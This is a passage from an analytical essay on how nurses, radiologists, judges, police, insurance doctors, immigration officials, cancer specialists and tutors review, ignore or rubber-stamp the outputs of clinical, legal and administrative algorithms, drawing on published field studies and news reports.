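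At the threshold for a red alert, the model's precision was 20 per cent, so about four in five red alerts were false alarms. Physicians therefore had some reason to be sceptical when a nurse called, and the nurse could say little in reply because the model gives no reasons for its scores. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls doctors asking why the system had picked out a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. The calls also went against the usual hierarchy, in which nurses do not tell doctors whom to worry about. Nor were the nurses in the room with the patient. They came from the cardiac intensive care unit, according to *Sepsis Watch*, an account by DIHI, the Duke innovation institute that ran the project.

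So the nurses worked out how to make the calls succeed. They began opening the patient's full record before they phoned, so that they could describe the patient's condition and answer questions. They thought about how to phrase the risk to each doctor, and they used what they knew about the emergency team's schedule, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls this repair work because the new tool had broken the normal relations between doctors and nurses, which somebody had to mend.

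None of this was in the design, even though two nurses helped to develop the system and staff trained the others one to one. The designers planned the phone call as a way to convey a risk category, but in practice it was an attempt to persuade someone. They had not prioritised explaining the model, partly because experts disagree about what sepsis is. Sendak and colleagues still think that a model's output doesn't have to be explainable, but they acknowledge that a clinical decision needs a justification, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes considerable labour. The nurses did much of that labour. Elish and Watkins blame a wider habit of valuing the people who build AI over those who make it work day to day.

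The nurses had a narrower influence than the Dutch intelligence officers. They affected how seriously a doctor took an alert, but not which alerts the doctor heard about. The doctor knew that a model was involved and could examine the patient. After a month, the nurses' feedback also went to a committee of hospital leaders and led to several workflow changes. A new version of the app followed a month later.

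This comparison also casts doubt on the idea that the Dutch officers replaced CAS because it was opaque. Sepsis Watch was harder to explain than a logistic regression, yet the nurses kept using it. The instruction to call about every patient and the developers' willingness to listen probably both made a difference, but two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

### Watching the model rather than the patient

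While the nurses watched patients, the developers tracked the software on a 55-inch monitor in their office, which showed the live app on one side and summaries of the model's output on the other. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34 per cent of the time, with about 29 hours of downtime. The team also watched for drift, a gradual change that makes a model less reliable. Drift can occur because the patients change, for example when the hospital admits more elderly people, or because the same measurements come to mean something different after doctors change how they treat an infection.

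This kind of monitoring is routine work for machine learning engineers. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), in fields including finance, chatbots and self-driving cars. The engineers take turns being on call and set automatic alerts for signs of trouble, such as missing data or a sudden shift in the predictions. Like the nurses with the old warning system, they start ignoring alerts when too many are false. When something is wrong, they can fix the data, retrain the model on newer examples, or roll back to an earlier version. Some keep an old or simple model ready for this purpose.

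An engineer who rolls back a model changes every decision that follows, which neither a nurse nor a police manager can do. But the engineer usually looks at totals, and the day's averages will look normal even if the model misses one patient with sepsis. A nurse looks at individual patients and can miss a fault that affects all of them. One of the four interruptions during the Duke pilot happened because the data had stopped updating, and a nurse could easily take a list of out-of-date scores to mean that little had changed. An organisation can therefore monitor its model closely while nobody checks individual decisions, or have someone check every decision and still not notice that the model has deteriorated.

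Duke had some links between interpreting the model's output and keeping the system working. Its one-page fact sheet advised clinicians to stop using the model if staff raised concerns or its performance declined. The clinical team had also discussed switching the system off if it failed to meet its targets, and an outside board monitored its safety. At CAS, an intelligence officer could email Dennis, which was a weaker link.

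### Finishing what the software cannot

Some companies hide their intermediaries from customers. *Ghost Work* (2019), by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, describes people who use online platforms to do small tasks that software can't complete. In one example, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and the software can't match his selfie to the photo on file. The company sends both pictures to a worker, possibly on another continent, who has a short time to say whether they show the same man. Her answer can determine whether he works that day, but she has no say over how strictly the software compares faces or what happens to drivers who fail.

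Benjamin Shestakofsky found a larger operation of this kind during 19 months at a start-up he calls AllDone, which connected customers with local tradespeople. *Working Algorithms* (2017) describes a team of contractors in the Philippines who did work that users assumed was automatic, including matching customers' requests to suitable sellers. The company was young and kept changing its product, so writing instructions for the contractors was often quicker than writing software. The contractors' judgment affected which sellers heard about a job. Managers and engineers in San Francisco decided the contractors' tasks and when software would take them over.

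Workers like these are gates in Baum and Laux's sense, not overseers. They may well notice that the software keeps failing on bearded drivers, for example, but they have nowhere to record this if their task offers only "match" or "no match".

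## What do professionals do with a recommendation?

The worker who compares two photographs of an Uber driver can only answer the question on her screen. A hospital radiologist who gets a computer's opinion on a scan is much better placed to oversee the software, because she has the scan in front of her, years of training, and the authority to sign a diagnosis that contradicts it. Even so, professionals with the same formal role, reviewing an output and then deciding, use that output in very different ways, and some don't use it at all.

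### Three departments, one procedure

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews. Because Urbanside trains students, its radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud, which makes it easier to tell whether they were really checking.

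The chest department's AI tool marked possible nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on lung CT scans. The breast department's tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In the children's department, a tool estimated "bone age", a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone.

All the tools used neural networks, performed roughly as well as radiologists in published tests, and gave no reasons for their output. In all three departments, the procedure was for a radiologist to study the images and form a view, then look at the tool's result, and then settle the final report. Everyone seemed to follow it, so judging by a log of clicks, all three departments would have seemed to make full use of their tools.

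In every department Lebovitz and her co-authors studied, the tool and the radiologist disagreed in most of the observed cases. The radiologists' responses to these disagreements differed by department.

### Reading a lung scan twice

A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. A radiologist looking for lung nodules scrolls quickly through five-millimetre slices, then more slowly through one-millimetre ones. She may see hundreds of small white circles, most of them normal tissue. To tell them apart, she follows a circle through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. She can also change the contrast, measure the circle, and look for it on an older scan. One doctor found a three-millimetre nodule that had been the same size five years before, and was happy to call it benign.

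Dr. T had finished this kind of analysis on one patient when he opened the tool's results. It had marked three nodules that he had not. He was puzzled because nothing on the screen showed why. He went back to the scan and examined each marked area. He rejected one mark and added the other two nodules to his diagnosis.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this an "AI interrogation practice", meaning work that relates the tool's claim to the expert's own knowledge. The name is slightly misleading, because Dr. T had no way to question the AI and never learned why it had picked those three places. Instead, he examined each place in the lung himself and made a separate decision about it. It would take years of follow-up to establish whether those decisions were correct.

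This kind of check can be quick and can end in rejection. Dr. F looked at two unexpected marks and saw that they were bits of bone protruding from the chest, which can resemble nodules. Overruling the tool made him more confident in his report, because he now knew what the marks were.

The chest radiologists came to depend on the tool. When its results failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without it. "Once in a while," she said, the tool found things "that you just couldn't see". Lebovitz and her co-authors worry that radiologists who routinely adopt a tool's suggestions may also reproduce its mistakes. Nothing in Dr. T's case suggests this, but it is a reasonable long-term concern for his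 department.

### Ignoring a mammogram result

Breast radiologists at Urbanside each evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Their tool added shapes to the mammogram, such as a triangle for calcifications, which are tiny flecks of calcium that occasionally signal early cancer. It usually marked more places than the radiologist had, and she would glance at the marks and move on. "I blow so many things off," said Dr. G, who complained that the tool picked up every scar and harmless fleck.

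The radiologists also disregarded the tool when it marked too little. If something on the image concerned them, they would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had found nothing there. This is understandable in doctors who fear missing a cancer, but it can send healthy women for more tests. Dr. L saw a patient whom a colleague had called back the week before because of a suspicious area. She noticed that the tool had not marked that area on the old mammogram, and after looking at the new images, she judged it benign. The tool may have been right, though only the patient's later health could confirm that.

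The bone-age radiologists were more enthusiastic about their tool, at least at first. One of them thought the task was "just pattern recognition" and so ideal for a computer. They compared a single x-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave its answers in years and months, such as 11 years and 8 months, and nobody could say how it arrived at the months. Dr. D estimated one boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She checked the x-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her answer.

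Lebovitz and her co-authors write that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its output "without much reflection". Their cases support only the first claim, since the breast radiologists did ignore the mammography tool. The bone-age tool would have been the easiest to accept unthinkingly, because its answer was already in the draft report when the radiologist opened the case, but radiologists there rarely changed their minds either. Dr. D did reflect, but made no progress. The article has no example from either department of a radiologist simply giving in to a result they disagreed with.

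### Why only one department checked

The tools had similar test results, so those results can't explain the difference. A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. All three tools performed well in published studies, but two departments almost never used them.

Lebovitz and her co-authors suggest that three things mattered. The first is how much evidence radiologists could check the tool against. They can view a CT scan in slices, adjust its brightness and compare it with earlier scans, but a second look at a hand x-ray shows them nothing new. The second is time, which was shortest in the breast department. The third is what radiologists thought the tool added. Those in the chest department believed it saw things they missed, while those in the breast department believed it mostly pointed at things they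 had already seen and dismissed.

Their account of the work suggests a reason for this last difference. Chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule and less about judging whether it was dangerous. Breast radiologists worried more about judging whether an abnormality was malignant than about finding it. Both tools mark locations, which helps with finding abnormalities, but an unexplained triangle on a fleck of calcium that the doctor has already considered does little to help the doctor decide what the fleck is.

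Three departments are too few to show which factor mattered most. A radiologist's opinion of the tool may also be both a cause and a result of whether she checks its marks. Dr. V kept checking the marks because some had turned out to be real. A breast radiologist who no longer examines the marks won't see the ones that might have changed her mind, so her low opinion of the tool will go uncorrected even if it is wrong.

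Explanations might have helped in the children's department. Dr. D wanted to know whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, because she would have disagreed with it if it did. The underlying algorithm could produce a map of the parts of the x-ray that mattered most, which she could have checked, but Urbanside's version did not include one.

### Radiologists in 2025 and 2026

The Urbanside observations are seven years old, and both the tools and their users have changed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a newer system on a much larger scale. The system checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills more than 30 per cent of untreated patients. An American hospital group introduced the system at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers tracked 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists.

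This tool labels each scan "clot" or "no clot". If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious region. A radiologist can therefore see the tool's result before forming her own opinion. The procedure at Urbanside was meant to prevent this.

Disagreement with the embolism tool was far less common than at Urbanside. Radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of its positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. Part of the gap comes from how disagreements are counted, since one extra circle on a lung scan counted as a disagreement at Urbanside, while the embolism tool gives only one finding for the whole scan. Radiologists also rejected fewer of the clots the tool reported over time, from 30 per cent in the first year to 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham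 and colleagues say that radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right or may have developed automation bias, and the rejection rate alone is consistent with both.

The averages hide large differences between people. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered over the alerts with the mouse, as a rough sign of attention:

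| Share of alerts hovered over | Agreement when the tool reported a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The groups in the top and bottom rows disagreed with the tool equally often, but probably for different reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors interpret the top row as "passive bypass" and the bottom row as "active vetting", which resembles the contrast between Urbanside's breast and chest departments. Hovering is a crude measure because a radiologist could study the scan closely without touching the alert.

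Some managers use agreement rates to spot radiologists who rely on a tool too much or too little. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that if a tool is 95 per cent accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 per cent of its results, "we go talk to that rad". This is a sensible way to catch extreme cases, but a radiologist can pass the test without checking anything. If a tool is right on 950 scans out of 1,000 and a radiologist rejects 50 of its results at random, her acceptance rate is 95 per cent, the same as the tool's accuracy. On average, she has caught two or three of the tool's 50 errors and rejected 47 or 48 correct results.

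Interviews and surveys from the same period confirm that practice still varies a great deal. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study about chest x-rays, radiologists described a routine very like Dr. T's. They read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI, and return to the film wherever the two differ. If they do as they say, an ordinary x-ray can be enough to check the AI, without a stack of CT slices. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a 2025 case study of a Swedish hospital, one radiologist welcomed help with "boring and time-consuming" work in which it was easy to miss something. A colleague said the system very rarely flagged a false finding.

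Users of a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain were much less happy. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national American network. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 7 said the tool saved them time. Thirty-three trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two did when it disagreed.

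Even a radiologist who distrusts an alert may take another look at the scan because of it. Twenty of the 65 respondents said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 23 thought the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Specialists in brain imaging were the most likely to say that false alarms took more time than the tool was worth (12 of 23, against 10 of 42 other radiologists). That fits the pattern at Urbanside, since specialists presumably have the least to gain from a second opinion. Del Gaizo and colleagues also found a motive for compliance other than trust, as 21 respondents felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool. These are all self-reports, and although only four people admitted to examining a scan less thoroughly when the tool had found nothing, others may not notice that they do this.

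### Scores that nobody can check on the spot

A radiologist who doubts a mark made by software can look at the lung again, but a judge can't check a risk score this way because it concerns something that has not happened yet. This may be one reason why professionals outside medicine have often avoided recommendations.

Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes Angèle Christin's comparison of two such settings. She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 she studied four criminal courts, three American and one French. The newsrooms' managers had put audience-tracking programs such as Chartbeat on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the traffic on their stories. Some writers avoided the figures on principle. One had access to all the figures but preferred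 not to look because they were "kind of stressful".

Many judges and prosecutors did not use the courts' tools for estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Some distrusted the private companies behind the tools, and a former prosecutor objected that the results could only be as good as the data, which were controversial. In both professions, managers liked to call their organisation modern and data-driven, while staff quietly avoided relying on the technology. Christin concluded that technology changes things, "but perhaps not always as much as we think", as quoted by Stanford News.

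Staff can also game a tool. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, summarises research, including work by Christin and Sarah Brayne, in which court officers adjusted the criteria they entered until the score matched their own opinion of the defendant. This is harder to detect than a judge departing from a recommendation, because the file shows no discrepancy between the score and the officer's opinion.

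In his own, more recent study, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges decided whether to detain people before trial, usually in about five minutes. Their tools were fairly simple statistical formulas whose developers had chosen the inputs by hand. The same judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, though Esthappan had expected each judge to do one or the other.

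Judge Brown said that when a score was high, he looked for the reason to see whether he agreed. He also found scores most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file, because he could go straight to the number. He therefore relied on the score most when he was least able to check it. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine, and the score did not account for weapons. She disagreed with the scores in opposite directions, but each time she could name a fact that the score weighted wrongly or left out.

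Other uses had more to do with appearances. Judges in the hearings Esthappan observed usually opened by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from it, they said they were doing so "despite" the score. Judge Hall admitted to citing the score as a justification when a victim wanted someone locked up and he did not. A judge who releases someone against a high score may end up in the newspaper if that person is arrested again, but runs no such risk by being harsher than the score suggests. Esthappan found judges invoking scores when it was politically convenient and ignoring them when it wasn't, which lets them keep their discretion and gives them something to blame.

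### Police officers who would rather switch it off

While the Dutch intelligence officers rewrote predictions before patrols saw them, some British police managers hoped to send predictions straight to officers' phones. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, interviewed 40 members of four large police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including a chief inspector who was developing an app to do this. It would direct officers to a hotspot and give them a task, such as patrolling on foot for 20 minutes. He wanted to steer officers because, he said, they liked to drive on the main roads towards the city centre and missed the hotspots in the side streets. He expected some reluctance, so he proposed to award points for following instructions and publish the scores.

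Many officers with experience of these tools were unimpressed. Some complained that the predictions were obvious. A detective inspector who had tried software for domestic violence cases found that it named the people she already expected, given their history. Others worried about bias. One pointed out that the police disproportionately stop and search young black men, so a model trained on those records would pick them out. Another said that "hotspots get hotter" because sending patrols to a hotspot produces more reports from it.

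These objections are reasonable, but they support somewhat less than the officers wanted. A prediction that is obvious to a specialist detective may be new to a constable in her first month. And the officers' remedy for biased predictions was to rely more on their own discretion, the source of the biased records.

The most sceptical officers said they would deactivate the software or, if their superiors were monitoring its use, turn it on and rarely follow it. Sandhu and Fussey describe the second tactic as gaming the gamification. They say only a few officers were this reluctant. They did their interviews while forces were still trialling the technology, and the answers can't show where anyone actually patrolled.

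### Ignoring a system and controlling it

A professional who ignores a recommendation keeps control of the decision, and a bad recommendation does no harm if nobody follows it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of a court risk tool in which judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which limited some of the tool's potential harms and some of its potential benefits.

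Ignoring a tool is a poor form of oversight because it doesn't separate the tool's good outputs from its bad ones. If the tools at Urbanside had produced different marks, Dr. T would have examined different parts of the lung and might have reached a different diagnosis. A breast radiologist who ignores every mark would have written the same report. She controls the diagnosis, but she isn't overseeing the tool. People who ignore every output are doing the job by hand, so when Lebovitz and her co-authors call unengaged use "much closer to automation", the description fits only people who accept every output.

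One objection is that professionals have little time, and a doctor who has seen a hundred useless alerts is right to stop reading them. Deciding that a tool isn't worth consulting is a judgment about the tool, and it may be better informed than the buyer's. This seems correct for someone who has tested the tool against her own cases and would look again if it improved. It is a weaker defence of someone who never looked, like the writer who found the figures stressful, though the two behave identically from the outside.

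Ignoring an output also does not remove all of its effects. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors studied, a radiologist can disregard every orange alert, but the tool has still moved the flagged scans to the front of her queue, and other patients wait behind them. To change that, she would have to persuade someone to alter the queue.

Professionals who privately ignore a system's recommendations can even help keep a bad system in use. A police officer who leaves a crime prediction app running but patrols wherever he likes avoids its predictions only on his own shift, and his commanders will conclude from the usage figures that he has adopted the technology. By contrast, when Kent Police did not renew its licence for the prediction software PredPol after one of Britain's most publicised trials of it, the decision covered every officer in the force.

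## Why does review turn into rubber-stamping?

A reviewer who approves whatever a system produces is no longer making the decision, even if they sign the form, whereas a police officer who ignores a crime prediction app still decides where to patrol. Carelessness explains some rubber-stamping, but probably not most of it. In the best-documented cases, people had too little time to check, disagreeing took more effort than agreeing, their skills were fading, or they couldn't see that their checks made any difference.

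### Too little time

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, employs doctors to decide whether it will pay for treatment. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

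Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the billed procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the refusal. Former employees said the medical directors signed in batches without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

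PxDx follows a written list and does not learn from data, so Cigna is right that it is not machine learning. In its public reply, Cigna also said that this "simple sorting technology" involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and in a court filing Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". But a fixed procedure for turning codes into a result is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

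Cigna reviewed claims this quickly to save money. Refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse to screen it and a medical director to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Many common tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, which an internal presentation estimated would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A full review of each claim would have used up the saving. PxDx made the refusals worthwhile because a doctor still signed them but spent almost no time on them.

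One of those signatures, that of medical director Cheryl Dopke, was on Cigna's letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often a proper review would change the result, and judging by the second doctor's letter, looking at the records doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. But Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, so most such mistakes would never be discovered.

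Cigna says PxDx is meant to pay doctors faster. By its figures, the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and its refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. By the time a claim is refused, the patient has already had the treatment, and the doctor can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code. Cigna's lawyers gave a fuller answer in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients who accuse the company of rubber-stamping. They call the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate, without offering another, and say medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before signing.

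The two sides are closer on the facts than they sound, since Cigna's list does not include the patient's medical record either. They mainly disagree about whether a doctor who looks at the codes again has reviewed the claim. A doctor who only repeats the software's comparison can catch a software error, but can't notice that the codes fail to describe the patient's circumstances. The lawsuit was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, when both sides proposed a timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under that timetable, arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action would alone last until March 2027.

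Time pressure can have the same effect when the recommendation comes from a person. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, a medical director who had nothing to do with PxDx. She reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about, and she found more and more mistakes in the files. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. But this checking made her slower than many of her colleagues, some of whom, she said, kept pace by quickly denying requests. She said her bosses warned her in late 2020 that she might lose her job if she did not speed up.

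Shepherd, in a ProPublica newsletter, reports that Cigna described Day as disgruntled. Day's account is one side of a dispute, but the company's own spreadsheets show that it timed its doctors. According to a copy of the article on the website of PNHP, an American physicians' group, the spreadsheets listed a "handle time" of four minutes in early 2022 for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time for a decision, while Day said it was the maximum allowed. PxDx claims took far less time. Dopke refused 121,000 of them in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At four minutes each, they would take her more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

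### When it costs more to disagree

Reviewers with more time may still agree with a recommendation to save themselves trouble. The Home Office, Britain's immigration ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out migrants' cases and recommend what officials should do next. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents about IPIC that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens can stay in Britain. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation, but they have to write an explanation only if they reject it.

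Suppose an official must spend ten minutes writing an explanation for each recommendation they reject, and they have doubts about six of the day's recommendations. Accepting all six saves an hour. The official may handle every clear-cut case properly and still accept the doubtful ones, which most need a person's judgment.

The Home Office's reply appears in a decision by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, about one of these information requests. The ministry says that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", that it "is not trained", and that it applies business rules, which include or exclude cases according to set conditions. It also says that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for how many to accept or reject. The reply rules out acceptance targets but doesn't address Privacy International's concern about caseload targets and backlogs. An official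 who has to get through a certain number of cases has a reason to take the quicker option, whatever decision managers would prefer.

Requiring officials to explain rejections in writing shows managers where the tool goes wrong and discourages officials from rejecting recommendations on a whim. But officials who accept a recommendation don't have to show that they thought about it. An organisation could also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances, although officials might soon learn to paste in a stock sentence.

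Privacy International also complains that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. This is weaker evidence of a push towards accepting, because a nervous official might prefer to reject if a mistaken acceptance becomes final sooner.

Accepting a mistaken recommendation could be serious, since Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If a record is wrong, a rule that works perfectly can still recommend action against the wrong person, and an official would have to check the record against another source to notice. The documents describe how IPIC works but not how officials behave, and Privacy International gives no figure for how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations. It complained to the regulator in August 2025 about the Home Office's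 large-scale processing of migrants' data through IPIC and a second tool.

Paperwork is only one possible cost. Del Gaizo and colleagues' radiologists worried about legal liability, and Esthappan's judges about bad headlines.

### Skills that fade

Reviewers need to be able to recognise a bad output, even when they have plenty of time and no form to fill in. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year spent with cancer specialists who were worried about losing this ability.

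The specialists plan radiation treatment, which must destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. A radiation oncologist directs the patient's care, a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist works out the plan. Mistakes are hard to correct. As one oncologist said, "There are no undo buttons in this field." A North American hospital system with five sites had bought an AI tool, called RadPlan in the paper, that drafts the plan for staff to review and adjust.

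Ehsan and colleagues followed the first 12 months of routine use. They studied 42 participants (15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators) through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, in which clinicians talked through their reasoning as they worked.

RadPlan was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning was 15 per cent faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. But the researchers noticed that a dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. "It's so tempting to just accept!" she told them. The performance figures didn't show this change because no errors occurred and the quality of plans stayed within acceptable limits.

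Some of her colleagues described similar changes in themselves. One specialist admitted, "I approve too quickly." A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, "even when they're not perfect". A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but this now happened less often.

After about six months, the complaints became more specific. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to plan without the AI, they could do it, but it took longer than it used to and they felt uncomfortable. A physicist said he sometimes doubted himself when he disagreed with the AI, which may be what automation bias feels like.

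If these accounts are right, rubber-stamping can reinforce itself. People who accept the first plan get less practice at making their own, so they become worse at spotting problems in the next one and have more reason to accept it. The study makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. It had no comparison group, the exercise without AI was informal, and nobody measured whether clinicians had become worse at spotting a bad plan, which is a different skill from making a good one quickly. The paper also quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14 although its list stops at 12, so the attribution of individual remarks may be unreliable.

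Some of the reduced checking was probably sensible. Even sceptics thought it was rational to trust RadPlan on routine cases, and a senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. The greater concern is for newer staff, who sometimes felt too secure even with complex cases. Dosimetrists who learn the job with RadPlan may never develop the intuition that veterans risk losing.

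A few people kept in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another had his team guess RadPlan's output before running it, with a free coffee for whoever came closest. These were private habits. When a physicist at a workshop argued for official practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

When staff asked for a better way to judge how far to rely on RadPlan, the researchers added a display next to the AI's predictions that showed who had done what on a case, when and why. In an entry, a colleague might explain that a patient's visa restricted the choice of treatment, information the AI had no access to. To keep the display from turning into surveillance, the team showed these entries only to clinicians, let them hide their names, and kept the data separate from performance figures.

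Clinicians said the display made them less inclined to accept the AI's plan without question. Seeing colleagues override the AI showed them where it tended to fail, and reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a sign of slipping attention. They also said they learned from how others handled difficult cases. One oncologist reported that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. This is the study's most concrete result, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how many plans the team checked or how many violations it caught before the display was introduced. Ehsan and colleagues don't compare approval times or error rates before and after, so the evidence that the display worked comes mostly from its users' accounts.

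The display also changed what people gained by disagreeing. The team fended off a staff cut using its records, which showed that people were catching things the AI had missed. A dosimetrist at a later workshop said that by documenting each rejection, "I'm building a case file for my own necessity". At the Home Office, writing a reason is extra work for whoever disagrees, but here it helped the person who wrote it. That gives clinicians a good reason to look for the AI's mistakes, and perhaps also to exaggerate them.

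### Tedious work with no visible effect

The eight university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months had few of these problems. They taught a statistics course in which 159 students did weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors read only a selection of the 2,493 interactions students had with it over the term. Their workload was manageable, they had considerable freedom in how they did it, and the purpose of the job was to criticise the assistant. They still called the reviewing "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore".

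The conversations were repetitive, but at a workshop after six weeks the tutors complained most that they couldn't tell whether their comments did anything. The comments had not yet changed the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before exposing students to the results. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the tutors gave feedback for two months without seeing any effect. One tutor described giving feedback on misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit". Another found the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because he had signed up to help students. The tutors also mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

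In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
- a button to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revised set of instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback so far, which mainly told it to explain less of the context and give less revealing hints

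The tutors liked the filter because it let them concentrate on the more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them what one called "a sense of community". In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. But despite what they said about sharing, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that some contact with other people may have made the tutors more aware of how little they had.

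All eight tutors still raised doubts about their impact at the second workshop, after 12 weeks. One had noticed the change in the assistant's behaviour, but a single revision did not persuade the group that their reviews would keep having an effect. One tutor was still asking whether anybody would value the reviews. Some tutors used the messaging feature to write directly to students who had seen a mistake, so they could at least correct it for them, though the students couldn't reply. One tutor misunderstood the feature and used it to send feedback to the AI.

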